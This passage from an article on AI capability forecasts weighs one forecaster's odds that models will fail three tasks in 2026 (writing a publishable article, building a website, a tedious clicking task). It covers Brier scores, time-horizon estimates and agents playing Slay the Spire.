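The article is the best test of judgment. Claude had all the results of a forecasting survey, but it left out some of the questions and gave unsupported explanations for what the forecasters got wrong. Ho sent about forty comments, and Claude fixed some of the problems but introduced others. Ho expected slower progress in writing than in coding, partly because good writing is hard to measure and therefore hard to train for. The third task takes him about two hours of tedious clicking but needs almost no judgment.

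Ho's estimates imply a 77% chance that models would still fail all three tasks at the end of the year, if the outcomes were independent (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90). If they did fail all three, his average Brier score would be 0.0075, which is excellent. But because he made only three predictions, a model succeeding at just the third task would raise his average to 0.27, slightly worse than if he had said 50% for everything.

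Ho's low probabilities for the first two tasks look reasonable so far. Epoch's autumn tests included similar work (short research reports and interactive data tools), and no model passed in Hong's November round. The comparison is imperfect for the article because the models in the later tests had one attempt and received no comments.

One of his assumptions for the website already looks too cautious. He expected models to reach a time horizon of about a day by the end of 2026, but by March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was half that, with a wide margin of error. Cotra had also forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, and said in March that this felt much too conservative.

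His estimate for the third task seems the most likely to be wrong. In February, agents struggled to copy text from one window to another. By October, according to Mantell and Stewart, the best models were winning over 90% of their runs of the strategy game Slay the Spire at its basic difficulty, after struggling to beat it six months before. Playing the game requires them to click the right things on a screen for long stretches. Publishing an article is different work, but it needs some of the same skills.

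People who expect a ceiling would also have predicted failure in 2026, so this year's failures don't count for or against them. Ho's forecasts for later dates are more useful. He gives even odds that by early 2029 a model will write an article he would publish. Someone who believes that current training can't produce that kind of judgment should give much lower odds for a model that has learned only from current training.
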